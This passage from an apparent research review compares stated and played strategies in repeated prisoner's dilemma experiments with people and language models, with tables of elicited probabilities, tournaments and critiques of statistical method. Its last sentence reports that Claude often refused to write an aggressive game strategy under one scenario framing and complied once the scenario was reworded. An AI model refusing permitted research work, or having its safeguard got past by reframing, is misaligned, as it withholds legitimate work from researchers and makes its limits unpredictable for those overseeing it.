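| Always defect | 22% | 12% |
| Tit-for-tat with an opening defection | 0% | 12% |

The same few strategies dominate in both columns, but grim trigger is more than three times as common in the second. Some of this difference may come from the classification, since the second column counts a rule set as grim trigger if it belongs to a group that resembles grim trigger. The experiments also involved different people. Neither set of percentages is a safe guide to how common these strategies are in general.

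Classifying strategies by behavior avoids treating two strategies as different when their rules differ but they always play the same way. Suppose two participants cooperate in the first round and by default after that. One adds a rule to defect after DD, and the other adds a rule to cooperate after DD. These rules contradict each other, but both participants always cooperate, because they never defect and so never reach DD.

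The choice of opponents matters just as much. When Romero and Rosokha paired the eight most common strategies in all 64 ways, they got only eight different sequences of moves, too few to distinguish some of the more patient strategies. They used random opponents because these create histories that the participants' own strategies would rarely produce against one another.

### Did the rules match what people did?

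When participants could override their rules, they did so in 4% of moves, and in only 2% by the last of those ten games. These low rates are encouraging, but they may understate how often participants disagreed with their rules. A participant who disliked a prescribed move could edit the rules mid-game and accept the new move, which counted as agreement. Each override also triggered a reminder that the rules would soon play alone. And because most moves follow common histories, participants could have disagreed with their rules much more often after rare histories without raising the overall rate above 2%.

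The comparison between groups is cleaner. In games 11 to 20, the group building rules cooperated in 61% of rounds and the group playing directly in 66%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The standard errors were four and five points, so the data are also compatible with a gap of about 15 points. Even two groups with the same average cooperation can retaliate and forgive differently.

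For the last ten games, the group that had built its rules first went back to direct play, and its cooperation rate rose to 76%, from 56% over the last 20 games that the rules played. Some of the rise may be due to the change in who was playing, because one session ran out of time and only 26 of the group's 44 members played these games. But the other group's rate, with its rules still playing, rose only from 65% to 67%. Romero and Rosokha suggest that people were still learning while their rules played. If so, the rules were accurate when the participants wrote them but out of date 30 games later.

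### Rules that end long cooperation

Participants made about three quarters of their moves using short rules, but 65 of the 82 at some point used a rule that depended on at least the previous three rounds. Rules to defect after two or more consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation were especially common. Forty participants had one, and 33 of them used it. The researchers think such a rule may be a way to test whether the other player can be exploited, which is more useful to know in a long game.

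Take a tit-for-tat player who adds a rule to defect after four rounds of mutual cooperation. Against someone who always cooperates, she gets 50 points every fifth round and the other player never responds. Against tit-for-tat, the test starts an endless alternation between 50 and 12, which is only slightly worse than steady cooperation. Against grim trigger, it ends cooperation for good. With these payoffs and a stopping probability of 0.05, her expected points per round are:

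| Opponent | Plain tit-for-tat | With the extra rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 32 | 35.2 |
| Tit-for-tat | 32 | 31.6 |
| Grim trigger | 32 | 26.8 |

Grim trigger was more common in this experiment than unconditional cooperation (21% against 4%), so defecting to test whether an opponent cooperated unconditionally was likely to do more harm than good. The worst-performing rule set included such a test. It defected after four rounds of mutual cooperation but otherwise cooperated nearly always.

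To measure the effect of longer memory, Romero and Rosokha deleted every rule that depended on more than the previous round and simulated play between the strategies again. Cooperation stayed at 69% in the first four rounds but rose from 54% to 66% in the last four. A memory-one questionnaire would therefore have predicted early cooperation well but missed much of the later decline, because it records only one response to CC, while these participants' responses depended on how many rounds of CC had come before.

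### Choosing from a list when moves can go wrong

*Individual versus group choices of repeated game strategies* (Cason and Mui, 2019) used a noisy version of the game, in which chance could reverse an intended move. The game ended after each round with probability 0.125, so it lasted eight rounds on average. Participants picked a strategy from a list of 20 instead of constructing one. Some decided alone, and others in groups of three by majority vote.

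Always defect was the most popular choice for both individuals and groups, although groups chose forgiving and tit-for-tat strategies more often than individuals. The other two most common choices were tit-for-two-tats and a lenient version of grim trigger, which begins permanent punishment only after two consecutive rounds with a defection. Leniency makes sense in a noisy game because a single defection may be an accident. Both lenient strategies need more than the five numbers that define a memory-one strategy.

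Cason and Mui were interested in groups and in how people experiment with strategies, so their result is better evidence of which strategies people pick than of whether people would play that way unaided. The list may also have shaped the choices, since someone who had never thought of waiting for a second defection could adopt the idea after seeing it there.

### Do people have a complete strategy to report?

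Cooper and Kagel give some reason to doubt the assumption, made so far in this report, that a participant has a strategy for the researcher to collect. They had teams of two play a repeated prisoner's dilemma without noise and studied the partners' discussions. The strategies they identified from the discussions differed from those that a standard statistical method inferred from the moves. They attribute the difference to teams improvising as the game went on. Teams that raised the level of cooperation mostly did so by cooperating unilaterally in the hope that the opponent would follow.

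The strategy method makes a player who improvises come up with a plan. Her stated strategy can be sincere and still differ from how she would have played, because she had not decided how to respond to, say, a third defection before the researcher asked.

Most of these procedures accept only one definite move for each history, so they cannot record randomised strategies. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, let participants state probabilities instead, and a majority randomised. With experience, their strategies became less random and moved towards three simple deterministic ones. Intermediate probabilities therefore partly reflect inexperience, and a strategy elicited early may be more random than the same person's later play.

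### Programming a delegate

People increasingly have a practical reason to state a strategy in advance, because a program will act for them. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*. In their game, group members contribute to a common fund and keep their remaining money only if the fund reaches a target. Participants programmed agents to contribute for them, then could reprogram the agents before playing again with the same group.

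As the paper's title indicates, people could aim their delegates at the right outcome, but not precisely. In this game, a group that ends one unit short of the target loses its money, just as a group that ends far short does. Someone playing directly can see the shortfall coming and add a little more in the last round, but a delegate does so only if its programmer thought of that case. A stated strategy can therefore express a person's intention well and still do worse than that person would have done by playing directly.

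Delegation may also change what people want to do. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an earlier experiment on the same kind of game. Groups cooperated more and succeeded more often when participants delegated to an artificial agent, though the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* describes a wider test that Terrucha and Nils Köbis are now running, which is to involve 3,200 participants and four games. Participants decide for themselves, have to delegate, or choose whether to delegate, and the delegates range from rule-based systems to language models. In the first results, delegation made people more generous in the dictator game, where one player alone decides how to divide a sum of money, but the prisoner's dilemma did not follow that pattern.

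These delegation experiments do not show whether the program misstates what its author would do or whether she chooses differently because a program will act for her. The distinction matters a great deal for learning how she herself retaliates and forgives, but not for predicting what the program will do.

### Applying the methods to AI agents

Payment is hard to carry over to experiments with language models. In the human experiments, money gave people a reason to take care over rules that would later be used to play for them. Telling a language model that its strategy will be used to play in its place only adds a sentence to the prompt, and a researcher would have to measure that sentence's effect. The binding stage carries over easily, since a researcher can run any agent's stated rules against the same opponents that the agent faces in play.

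People and language models also differ in how they learn. Romero and Rosokha's students had played at least ten games before they wrote a rule. A language model that answers in independent calls has no such practice, although its training data very probably covered tit-for-tat and Axelrod's tournaments. Its stated strategy may be closer to a textbook's than to an experienced player's. Putting records of earlier games in the prompt supplies some experience, but the researcher is then studying the model together with those records. However, a fixed model with a fixed prompt does not change while its rules play 30 games.

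The human results on emotion cannot be used to correct a model's stated strategy. Even if people punish less when they state a strategy because they aren't angry yet, we cannot infer that a model's stated retaliation is too low, or by how much. Asking about each history in an independent call rules out fatigue. If the researcher asks about all the histories in one prompt, however, the answers can influence one another, just as a person who sees "if the other cooperates" beside "if the other defects" may be more inclined to answer them differently.

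Stated strategies and actual play are in some ways easier to compare in AI agents than in people. A student who has stated a strategy cannot then play as if nobody had asked, so Romero and Rosokha needed two groups. With AI agents, a researcher can start the same model afresh for each method, so neither task order nor differences between participants can explain a gap. Reliably distinguishing a cooperation rate of 61% from one of 66% also takes about 1,450 independent moves under each method, which are easier to collect from a model than from people.

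## Asking a language model for its move after every recent history

### The five prompts

A researcher can write any history into a language model's prompt, so the most direct way to obtain a memory-one strategy is to ask five questions, one for each of the strategy's five numbers. Pal and colleagues did this with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

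All five prompts begin with the same description of the game. The model interacts with "another agent" over "several rounds", and in each round both choose L or R without knowing the other's choice. The description includes the points for each outcome and the rule that the final reward is the total over all rounds. It leaves out the words "cooperate", "defect" and "prisoner's dilemma" to make the model less likely to repeat text about the game from its training data. L is the cooperative move and R is the defecting move, written C and D from here on.

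Only the end of the prompt varies. For p0, the prompt says that this is the first round. For pCD, it says that the model chose L in the previous round and the other agent chose R, so the model got 0 points and the other agent got 5. The other three histories follow the same pattern. The model must then answer with a single character and no explanation.

Pal and colleagues sent each prompt to each model 50 times and took the share of cooperative answers as the probability. They also calculated a Wilson interval for each share. If k of n answers are cooperative and p̂ = k/n, the interval is

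[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. The simpler textbook interval shrinks to a single point when all the answers agree, which happens often in these data, but the Wilson interval does not. It runs from 0.93 to 1 for 50 cooperative answers out of 50, and from 0.37 to 0.63 for 25 out of 50.

### The baseline strategies

| Model | (p0; pCC, pCD, pDC, pDD) | Closest named strategy | Endless game (w = 0) | w = 0.01 |
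|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | (1; 1, 0, 1, 1) | Forgiver | Partner | Not an equilibrium |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | (0.82; 1, 0, 0.02, 0.42) | Win-stay, lose-shift | Partner | Not an equilibrium |
| GPT-4o | (1; 1, 0, 0, 0) | Grim trigger | Partner and rival | Partner |
| GPT-5 | (1; 1, 0, 0.54, 1) | Forgiver | Partner | Not an equilibrium |
| Llama 3.3 70B | (1; 1, 0.26, 0.98, 0.56) | Generous tit-for-tat | Partner | Partner |

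Every model cooperated after CC in all 50 calls, and every model except Gemini always opened with cooperation. They responded differently to defection. Only Llama ever cooperated after CD. After DC, Claude and Llama returned to cooperation, GPT-4o and Gemini kept defecting, and GPT-5 was split almost evenly between the two moves.

The strategy names in the third column are approximate. Pal and colleagues say that they round the probabilities at 0.5 but apply the threshold flexibly. In this table they label Gemini, with a pDD of 0.42, as win-stay, lose-shift, but in a later treatment they use the label grim trigger for the same value. Llama's probabilities would round to Forgiver. They also fit generous tit-for-tat poorly, because that strategy cooperates with the same probability after CD and after DD, while the intervals for Llama's two probabilities (0.16 to 0.40 and 0.42 to 0.69) do not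 overlap.

Claude's and GPT-5's strategies stop being equilibria at w = 0.01 because both always cooperate after DD, which a permanent defector can exploit. Gemini's strategy fails because it sometimes defects in round one, so it earns only 2.96 points a round against a copy of itself, whereas Claude's strategy earns 2.98 against it. All three failures are small. About 2% of random opponents earn more against Claude's strategy than it earns against itself, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5's and below 0.01% for Gemini's.

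### Changing the stopping probability

In the next treatment, the prompt gave the probability that the interaction would end after each round as 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 or 0.5. A sensible player should become less forgiving as this probability rises, and at some point might stop cooperating altogether.

GPT-5 behaved roughly this way. Its pDC fell from 0.86 at w = 0.01 to 0.78 at w = 0.2 and 0.18 at w = 0.5. Its pDD also fell at w = 0.5, from 1 to 0.64. Gemini became less likely to open with cooperation. Claude played Forgiver throughout, even at w = 0.5, when the game lasts two rounds on average.

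Llama played grim trigger, or very nearly, at all four values of w, so the size of w made no difference. Adding the line to the prompt did change its play. Without the line, Llama cooperated in 49 of 50 calls after DC and 28 of 50 after DD. With the line and w = 0.01, it never cooperated after either. A game that lasts a hundred rounds on average is probably longer than "several rounds" suggests, so a longer future cannot explain why Llama became harsher. It was more likely responding to the wording.

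According to Pal and colleagues, an earlier paper, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata and colleagues, 2023), found an even stronger reaction to such wording, with OpenAI's GPT-4 defecting in every round once the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, however small. GPT-4o's elicited strategy always cooperated in the first round and after any round in which both players had cooperated.

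The counts for two models are uncertain because two tables in the supplement of Pal and colleagues disagree. For GPT-4o after DD, one table has 17, 17, 30 and 13 cooperative answers at the four stopping probabilities, while the other implies 41, 13, 27 and 28. Gemini's opening cooperation rate at w = 0.5 is 0.20 in one table and 0.46 in the other. Gemini's trend is the same in both tables, and GPT-4o's answers move up and down in both. If the tables come from separate runs of the same prompts, the difference between 17 and 41 is far too large to be sampling error, so something else changed between the runs.

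Llama's strategy was a partner at all four stopping probabilities, and GPT-4o's at all but the highest, while Gemini and GPT-5, the two models that adapted most sensibly, never produced an equilibrium. Passing the equilibrium tests doesn't show that Llama understood the game better, because a model that always plays grim trigger passes all four without adjusting to w.

### Changing the payoffs

Pal and colleagues also varied x in the version of the game where the payoff is 10 for mutual cooperation and x for mutual defection. A player who switches from C to D gains x whatever the other player does, so the incentive to defect grows as x rises. The table shows the probability of cooperating after DD.

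| Model | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 5 | x = 7 | x = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.38 |

Four of the five models became less willing to restart cooperation as doing so meant giving up a larger payoff, as they should in theory. Gemini also became less likely to cooperate in the first round, doing so 92% of the time at x = 1 and 10% at x = 9. Claude changed its strategy only at x = 10, where it switched to tit-for-tat. At that point the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection gives the same payoff as mutual cooperation.

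Llama's answers after CD are harder to explain. As x goes from 1 to 9, it cooperates 43, 13, 30, 17, 5, 17, 18, 22 and 17 times out of 50. The prompts for x = 2 and x = 3 differ only in a few digits, yet the jump from 13 to 30 between them is too large to be sampling error, and no theory of the game predicts it. At x = 10, Llama cooperates 47 times out of 50 with a player who has just exploited it, even though mutual cooperation no longer gives either player more than mutual defection does.

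Pal and colleagues don't report checking whether Llama understood the payoffs, so an odd answer in their data may reflect a strange strategy or a misreading of the rules. *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), by Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, checked for understanding by asking its models comprehension questions about the prompt.

### Adding one sentence

Nine further treatments each added one sentence to the baseline prompt. The table gives the closest named strategy according to Pal and colleagues, and ≈ marks an approximate match.

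| Added sentence | Claude | Gemini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | ≈ Always defect | ≈ Grim trigger |
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | Always defect | Always defect | Always defect | ≈ Always defect | ≈ Always defect |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | Always defect | ≈ Always defect | ≈ Always defect | ≈ Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
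| "Think about winning." | Always defect | ≈ Always defect | Always defect | ≈ Grim trigger | Grim trigger |
| "Play like a pro." | ≈ Win-stay, lose-shift | ≈ Grim trigger | ≈ Grim trigger | ≈ Win-stay, lose-shift | Grim trigger |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | Always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | Always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | Forgiver | ≈ Always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver |
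| "Think about fair outcomes." | Forgiver | ≈ Always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | Always cooperate | ≈ Forgiver |

The direction of these changes is unsurprising, but a single sentence moved both models from one end of the range to the other. With changes this large, "Claude's strategy" or "GPT-4o's strategy" has little meaning apart from a particular prompt.

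The most informative sentence in the prompts is "Maximize your own number of points." With it, Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o went from opening with cooperation in most or all calls to never doing so. Game theorists assume this goal anyway, so the sentence should hardly change the strategy of a player who already has it. The baseline prompt describes the reward but sets no goal, and the general instruction that accompanies every prompt is only "Follow specified goals". The baseline strategies therefore show what the models do when the prompt leaves the goal open.

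The defecting models also scored lower with the instruction than at baseline. When Pal and colleagues matched the five resulting strategies against one another at w = 0.01, the three defecting models averaged about 1.4 points a round, compared with 1.8 for Llama's grim trigger. At baseline, every model had averaged more than 2.9.

With each of the four cooperative sentences, all five models always cooperated in the first round, after CC and after DD. They differed mainly in pCD, and the strategy labels can obscure these differences. Under "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit", GPT-5 is labelled an approximate Forgiver, although it cooperated in 30 of 50 calls after CD, where a true Forgiver always defects. In an endless game, the true Forgiver is an equilibrium, but virtually every random opponent scores higher against GPT-5's strategy than that strategy scores against itself.

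### Tournaments among the elicited strategies

Pal and colleagues used the elicited strategies to calculate a round-robin tournament for each of 15 treatments: the baseline, "Play like a pro", the four stopping probabilities, and the nine payoff versions from x = 1 to x = 9. The models made no moves in these tournaments. The tournaments were calculated both with and without matches between each strategy and its own copy.

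The main text credits Claude with 12 wins out of 15 when copies meet and 11 when they do not, and puts it in the top three every time. The payoff tables in the supplement don't support this. In the version with copies, they give these results:

| Treatment | Highest total | Claude's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | GPT-5 | 2 |
| "Play like a pro" | Claude | 1 |
| w = 0.01 | Claude and GPT-5 | 1 |
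| w = 0.1 | Claude | 1 |
| w = 0.2 | Llama | 3 |
| w = 0.5 | Gemini | 5 |
| x = 1, 2 and 5 | Claude | 1 |
| x = 3 | All five tie | 1 |
| x = 4 | GPT-4o | 3 |
| x = 6 and 7 | GPT-4o | 4 |
| x = 8 | Gemini | 3 |
| x = 9 | Gemini | 5 |

By this count, Claude comes first or ties for first in seven tournaments and comes last in two. Forgiver does well when games are long and players give up little by cooperating, and badly otherwise, which is consistent with theory.

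Even the wins are a weak basis for ranking the models. At baseline, GPT-5 beat Claude by 14.9793 points to 14.9792. The four models that always open with cooperation each earn 3 points a round against one another, so only their matches with Gemini separate them. The tournament therefore mostly tests how well each strategy handles an occasional opening defection. Gemini comes last at baseline and first at x = 9, where it almost always opens with defection and the other models keep giving it chances to exploit them.

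The ranking also depends on the choice of treatments. When Pal and colleagues totaled the scores from the baseline and all nine added sentences, Llama came first and Claude third, because grim trigger did well in the treatments where most of the others defected.

### Showing the last two rounds

The memory-two version of the experiment used 21 prompts. The sixteen for later rounds each give both players' moves in the last two rounds.

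*An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior* (2023; journal version 2024), by Reiji Suzuki and Takaya Arita, had already used a similar procedure. Their players were copies of Meta's Llama 2, each with a personality description of about ten words, such as "Collaborative spirit with a dash of self-motivation." For each description, Suzuki and Arita asked the model 50 times for its move after each of the sixteen possible two-round histories. They then simulated games using the resulting probabilities. A full memory-two strategy has 21 probabilities, but they needed only 16 because they assigned the moves in the first two rounds arbitrarily.

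Descriptions that earned more points left more offspring, and a language model occasionally rewrote one to sound more or less cooperative. The populations often got stuck in defection, but cooperative descriptions kept coming back. Elicitation made this practical because 800 calls produced a strategy that could then play any number of simulated games without further calls. This shortcut is sound only if the model would have made the same moves in actual games, which the procedure cannot test.

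If an agent had a memory-one strategy, adding an older round to the prompt would not affect how often it cooperated. In the experiment by Pal and colleagues, it often had a large effect. The table gives the number of cooperative answers out of 50.

| Model | Last round | One-round prompt | CC before it | CD before it | DC before it | DD before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | CC | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
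| Claude | DC | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude | DD | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| GPT-5 | CD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 46 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | DD | 50 | 48 | 16 | 42 | 31 |
| Llama | CD | 13 | 38 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Llama | DD | 28 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The answers conflict most in the case where Claude has just exploited the other player. When the prompt showed only that round, Claude always returned to cooperation, like a player making amends. When the prompt also showed mutual cooperation in the round before, Claude always defected again, like a player who betrays a cooperative partner and keeps doing so.

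The one-round and two-round answers predict different play when two copies of Claude's strategy are cooperating and one defects by mistake. Under the one-round answers, the copies then take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round. Under the two-round answers, both defect every second round and take turns exploiting each other in the rounds between, for an average of 1.75 points. Both strategies count as partners in an endless game because neither defects against its copy unless there has been a mistake.

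An agent with a longer memory could answer the two kinds of prompt differently without being inconsistent. The one-round prompt leaves out the older round, so the agent has to guess it. Its cooperation rate should then be an average of its rates on the four two-round prompts, weighted by how likely it thinks each older round is. This cannot explain Llama's answers after DD. Llama cooperated in all 200 calls with the two-round prompts, so it should also have cooperated in every call with the one-round prompt, but it did so in only 28 of 50.

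Such an account fits Claude's moves after DC but not after DD. A Forgiver defects only after CD, so if Claude assumes it is one and sees that it just defected, it can infer that the round before was CD. After DC, Claude cooperated in all 50 calls when the prompt included that earlier round, as it did with the one-round prompt. The same inference applies after DD, but there Claude always cooperated with the one-round prompt and never did when the prompt showed CD followed by DD.

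A possible error in the prompt complicates the comparison. The two-round prompt printed in the supplement uses the same formula for both players' points in the last round, so a model that had just exploited the other player would read that both got 5. This may be only a misprint, but if the code also contained it, the model gave its answers after CD and DC in response to incorrect points. The error cannot explain the changes after CC and DD, because both players get the same number of points in those cases.

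GPT-4o's answers changed least. Its one-round strategy was grim trigger, and it kept defecting after nearly every two-round history that ended in a defection. But after CD followed by CC, it cooperated in 43 of 50 calls. It therefore behaves like the memory-one version of grim trigger, which resumes cooperation after CC, rather than the rule as stated in words, which never cooperates again after a defection.

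The extra round also changed the equilibrium results. All five baseline strategies are partners in an endless game, but only Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 remain partners with memory-two strategies when the stopping probability is negligible. Llama fails because it becomes too forgiving. The number of rounds shown is therefore itself an experimental treatment. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varies it in four repeated games and reports in its subtitle that expanded recall "erodes cooperative intent". Going from one round to two did not reduce cooperation uniformly here, since Claude became less cooperative after DC while Llama became more cooperative after DD.

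### What fifty calls measure

Pal and colleagues describe their calls as independent, meaning that none carries anything over from another. The Wilson interval requires a stronger condition, statistical independence, because it treats the 50 answers as separate draws from a single probability. Four of the models ran at temperature zero, so they should always pick the more probable letter. Gemini, GPT-4o and GPT-5 received the same seed in every call, which is meant to make the provider's software repeat the same random choices. The researchers chose settings that make the answers as alike as possible, but then treated the remaining differences as random sampling variation.

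At temperature zero, the recorded cooperation rate can differ from the model's probability of cooperating. If a model gives C a probability of 60% and D a probability of 40% after some history, it answers C every time, and the researcher records a 1. An intermediate result appears only when the two letters are nearly tied and small numerical differences between calls change the answer. Llama's 0.26 after CD may therefore reflect a near tie rather than a policy of forgiving about a quarter of the time, and at a higher temperature the same model might forgive about half the time. With an open-weight model such as Llama, which anyone can download and run, a researcher can avoid this problem by reading the probabilities of the two letters from a single call.

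The published interval is also too narrow if the answers are positively correlated, because correlated answers carry less information than independent ones. If every pair of the 50 answers has a correlation of 0.1, together they carry about as much information as 50/(1 + 49 × 0.1), or between eight and nine, independent answers. Fifty defections in 50 calls would then be compatible with a cooperation rate of up to about 31%, compared with the published upper limit of 7%.

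Even a 7% chance of defecting after CC is high for a repeated game, because if both players defect at that rate, mutual cooperation lasts only about seven rounds on average. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 380 independent calls with no defections.

More calls with the same prompt would still show only how the model responds to that wording. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026), which studies whether models can randomise as they intend to in a one-shot game, addresses this with 12 versions of each prompt. For its open-weight models, it has 40 valid replies to each version, or 480 per question. This gives a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points at a probability of one half, compared with about 14 points for 50 replies.

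Pal and colleagues used one wording for each history in the baseline, and in every prompt L was both the cooperative option and the first one listed. A model with a slight preference for L, or for whatever comes first, would look slightly more cooperative than it is. Such a preference can't fully explain the models' choices, because all five chose R almost every time when the prompt told them to exploit the other agent, but it could still decide the answer when the two options are nearly tied. Swapping the letters in half of the calls would remove this bias.

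The ban on explanations affected the models differently. Claude, GPT-4o and Llama had to give a letter with no written reasoning before it, while GPT-5 ran at high reasoning effort and could still work through the problem privately before answering. Comparing GPT-5 with the other three therefore also means comparing answers with and without reasoning. This may be why only GPT-5 defected in the last round when the models played games of a known length. *The Memory Curse* instead prompts every player to reason in up to 500 words before choosing.

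### Histories that never happened

The prompts describe rounds that never took place. When the model reads that it defected in the previous round, it has no record of that choice and no earlier reasoning behind it. It may treat the line as a fact about the game, or as a hint about the kind of player it is supposed to be. A model that treats it as a hint will defect again after DC and DD more often than it would under its own strategy.

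There is some evidence that a model's own last move matters a great deal in actual games. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) separates the effect of the partner's last move, which it calls reciprocity, from the effect of the agent's own last move, which it calls persistence. In the notation used here,

reciprocity = ½[(pCC + pDC) − (pCD + pDD)]

persistence = ½[(pCC + pCD) − (pDC + pDD)]

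Persistence was larger than reciprocity in all five models in the study, including Gemini 3.5, though only modestly for Claude. The strategies that Pal and colleagues elicited don't show this pattern. By the same formulas, Claude's Forgiver has a reciprocity of 0.5 and a persistence of −0.5. GPT-4o's grim trigger has 0.5 for both, and the other three models have lower persistence than reciprocity.

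The two studies used different models and payoffs, so the contrast doesn't show that either result is wrong. There is also reason to expect the contrast, because a move in an actual game reflects whatever led the agent to make it, including earlier rounds, and those influences usually still affect the next move. An invented move doesn't reflect those influences. History-by-history elicitation therefore measures how a model responds to a statement about its past, whereas persistence in play includes the effect of having had that past.

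A researcher can avoid inventing the agent's own move by asking only how it would respond to the other players' moves. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) does something like this in a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens a round, and every token a player puts in a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. The researchers vary the others' stated contribution from 0 to 20 tokens and record how much the model contributes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the equivalent would be asking for a reactive strategy, which ignores the agent's own last move. That would lose the distinctions between CC and DC and between CD and DD, which separate Forgiver from tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

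### Newer models and a single prompt

Newer models have since replaced all five that Pal and colleagues tested, and the baseline strategies reported for the old models may not describe the new ones. GPT-4o and GPT-5 come from the same developer but gave different answers after both DC and DD, so a shared name is weak evidence that two versions play the same strategy. Pal and colleagues propose their procedure as a standard tool for tracking new releases, which is practical because it needs only 250 calls per model. Nobody appears to have published results from repeating the five prompts on later models yet.

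Another obvious variation is to list all five situations in a single prompt and ask for five letters. This also seems to be missing from the published work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. It would cut the number of calls to a fifth. Putting the rules for retaliation and forgiveness side by side might make the model's answers more coherent, or might just lead it to reproduce a strategy from its training data.

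Asking for all five letters in one reply would also show which answers occur together. GPT-5 cooperated in 27 of 50 calls after DC and in all 50 after DD, and Llama cooperated in only some calls after both CD and DD. Because these were separate calls, a researcher can't tell whether Llama's cooperation after CD goes together with its cooperation after DD. With complete replies, the researcher could count how often each strategy came up and see whether the model was switching between a few recognisable strategies or varying its answers one history at a time.

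## Asking a language model to write its strategy as text or code

A researcher can also ask a language model for its whole strategy at once. The model describes in ordinary language how it would play the game, and another model call turns that description into a program. The program then makes every move without further input from the model. Entrants in Axelrod's tournaments and people who programmed delegates specified their strategies in much the same way, but by hand.

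### What a program adds and what can go wrong

A program can use the whole record of play, however long, to choose its next move, whereas a set of prompts about the last one or two rounds captures only responses to those rounds. It can count defections, keep a running score or search for patterns. Tit-for-two-tats takes one line of code, but it depends on the last two rounds, so answers about the last round alone cannot describe it. Running a program takes almost no compute, and a researcher can read it and test it on rare histories before it plays any opponent.

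A strategy written as text has to be translated into code before a program can play it, and the text can be ambiguous. Suppose a model writes "defect once the other player has defected twice", and the other player's first five moves are C, D, C, D, C. A program that counts all defections cooperates for four rounds, defects in round five and never cooperates again. A program that looks for two defections in a row cooperates throughout. Both readings are reasonable, but the first is a form of grim trigger and the second is very lenient.

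The format of the program can also limit the strategy a model writes. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), models write programs that play 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the game passes each program only the two players' moves from the previous round. A program that needs older moves has to store them itself, so a model that overlooks this will write a memory-one strategy even if it intended to use more of the history.

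Asking a model for a complete strategy also makes a textbook answer more likely. A model asked to design a strategy for repeated play will probably recognise the problem, even if the researcher disguises the game, as Pal and colleagues did.

### Aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for strategies for a 1,000-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. Each request specified an aggressive, a cooperative or a neutral attitude and used one of three prompt styles:

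- Default explains the game and asks for a strategy.
- Refine has the model criticise its first strategy and rewrite it.
- Prose describes a situation with the same structure, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, and avoids the language of game theory. The model adapts its strategy to the game only afterwards.

The researchers generated 25 strategies for each combination, 450 in total. GPT-4o wrote all the programs, including those for Claude's strategies, because the researchers were not studying coding ability. They checked the programs for safety and fixed bugs by hand where the intention was clear. Otherwise they deleted the strategy and generated another.

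Some researchers prefer written strategies to single moves for two main reasons. First, earlier work found that models choosing one move at a time miss simple patterns, such as an opponent who copies them, whereas many of the written strategies included working code to detect patterns. Second, users can inspect and test a program before they deploy it. Both are good reasons to let a program play, but the first is also a reason to expect the model to play differently from its program. If the model would overlook a copying opponent when choosing each move itself, a program that detects copying does not show how the model plays.

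The table gives average points per round under the Default prompt. In the noisy version, each intended move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Strategy | Opponent | GPT-4o | Claude | GPT-4o, noise | Claude, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Aggressive | 1.81 | 1.56 | 1.52 | 1.51 |
| Aggressive | Cooperative | 2.09 | 1.42 | 2.17 | 1.45 |
| Cooperative | Aggressive | 1.55 | 1.41 | 1.69 | 1.53 |
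| Cooperative | Cooperative | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.62 | 2.07 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 2.99 | 2.98 | 2.55 | 2.31 |

The attitudes clearly affected how much the strategies cooperated. GPT-4o's aggressive strategies cooperated in 26% to 30% of rounds, depending on the opponent. Its cooperative and neutral strategies almost always cooperated with each other, and most of them opened by cooperating and then played roughly tit-for-tat. Claude's strategies often compared the two players' running totals, which GPT-4o's did not. Some of Claude's aggressive strategies also offered cooperation after several rounds of mutual defection.

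Against a cooperative opponent, GPT-4o's aggressive strategies scored 2.09 points, while a cooperative strategy would have scored 3. Willis and colleagues also entered the strategies in a tournament against 11 human-written algorithms, repeated 200 times. The aggressive strategies again did badly, and the others did well.

The prompt style changed the strategies considerably. After GPT-4o criticised and rewrote its aggressive strategies, they cooperated more, and their payoff against cooperative strategies rose to 2.57. The scenario also mattered, as Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for scientists deciding whether to hide findings from a colleague, but complied when the researchers changed the scenario to commercial engineering.

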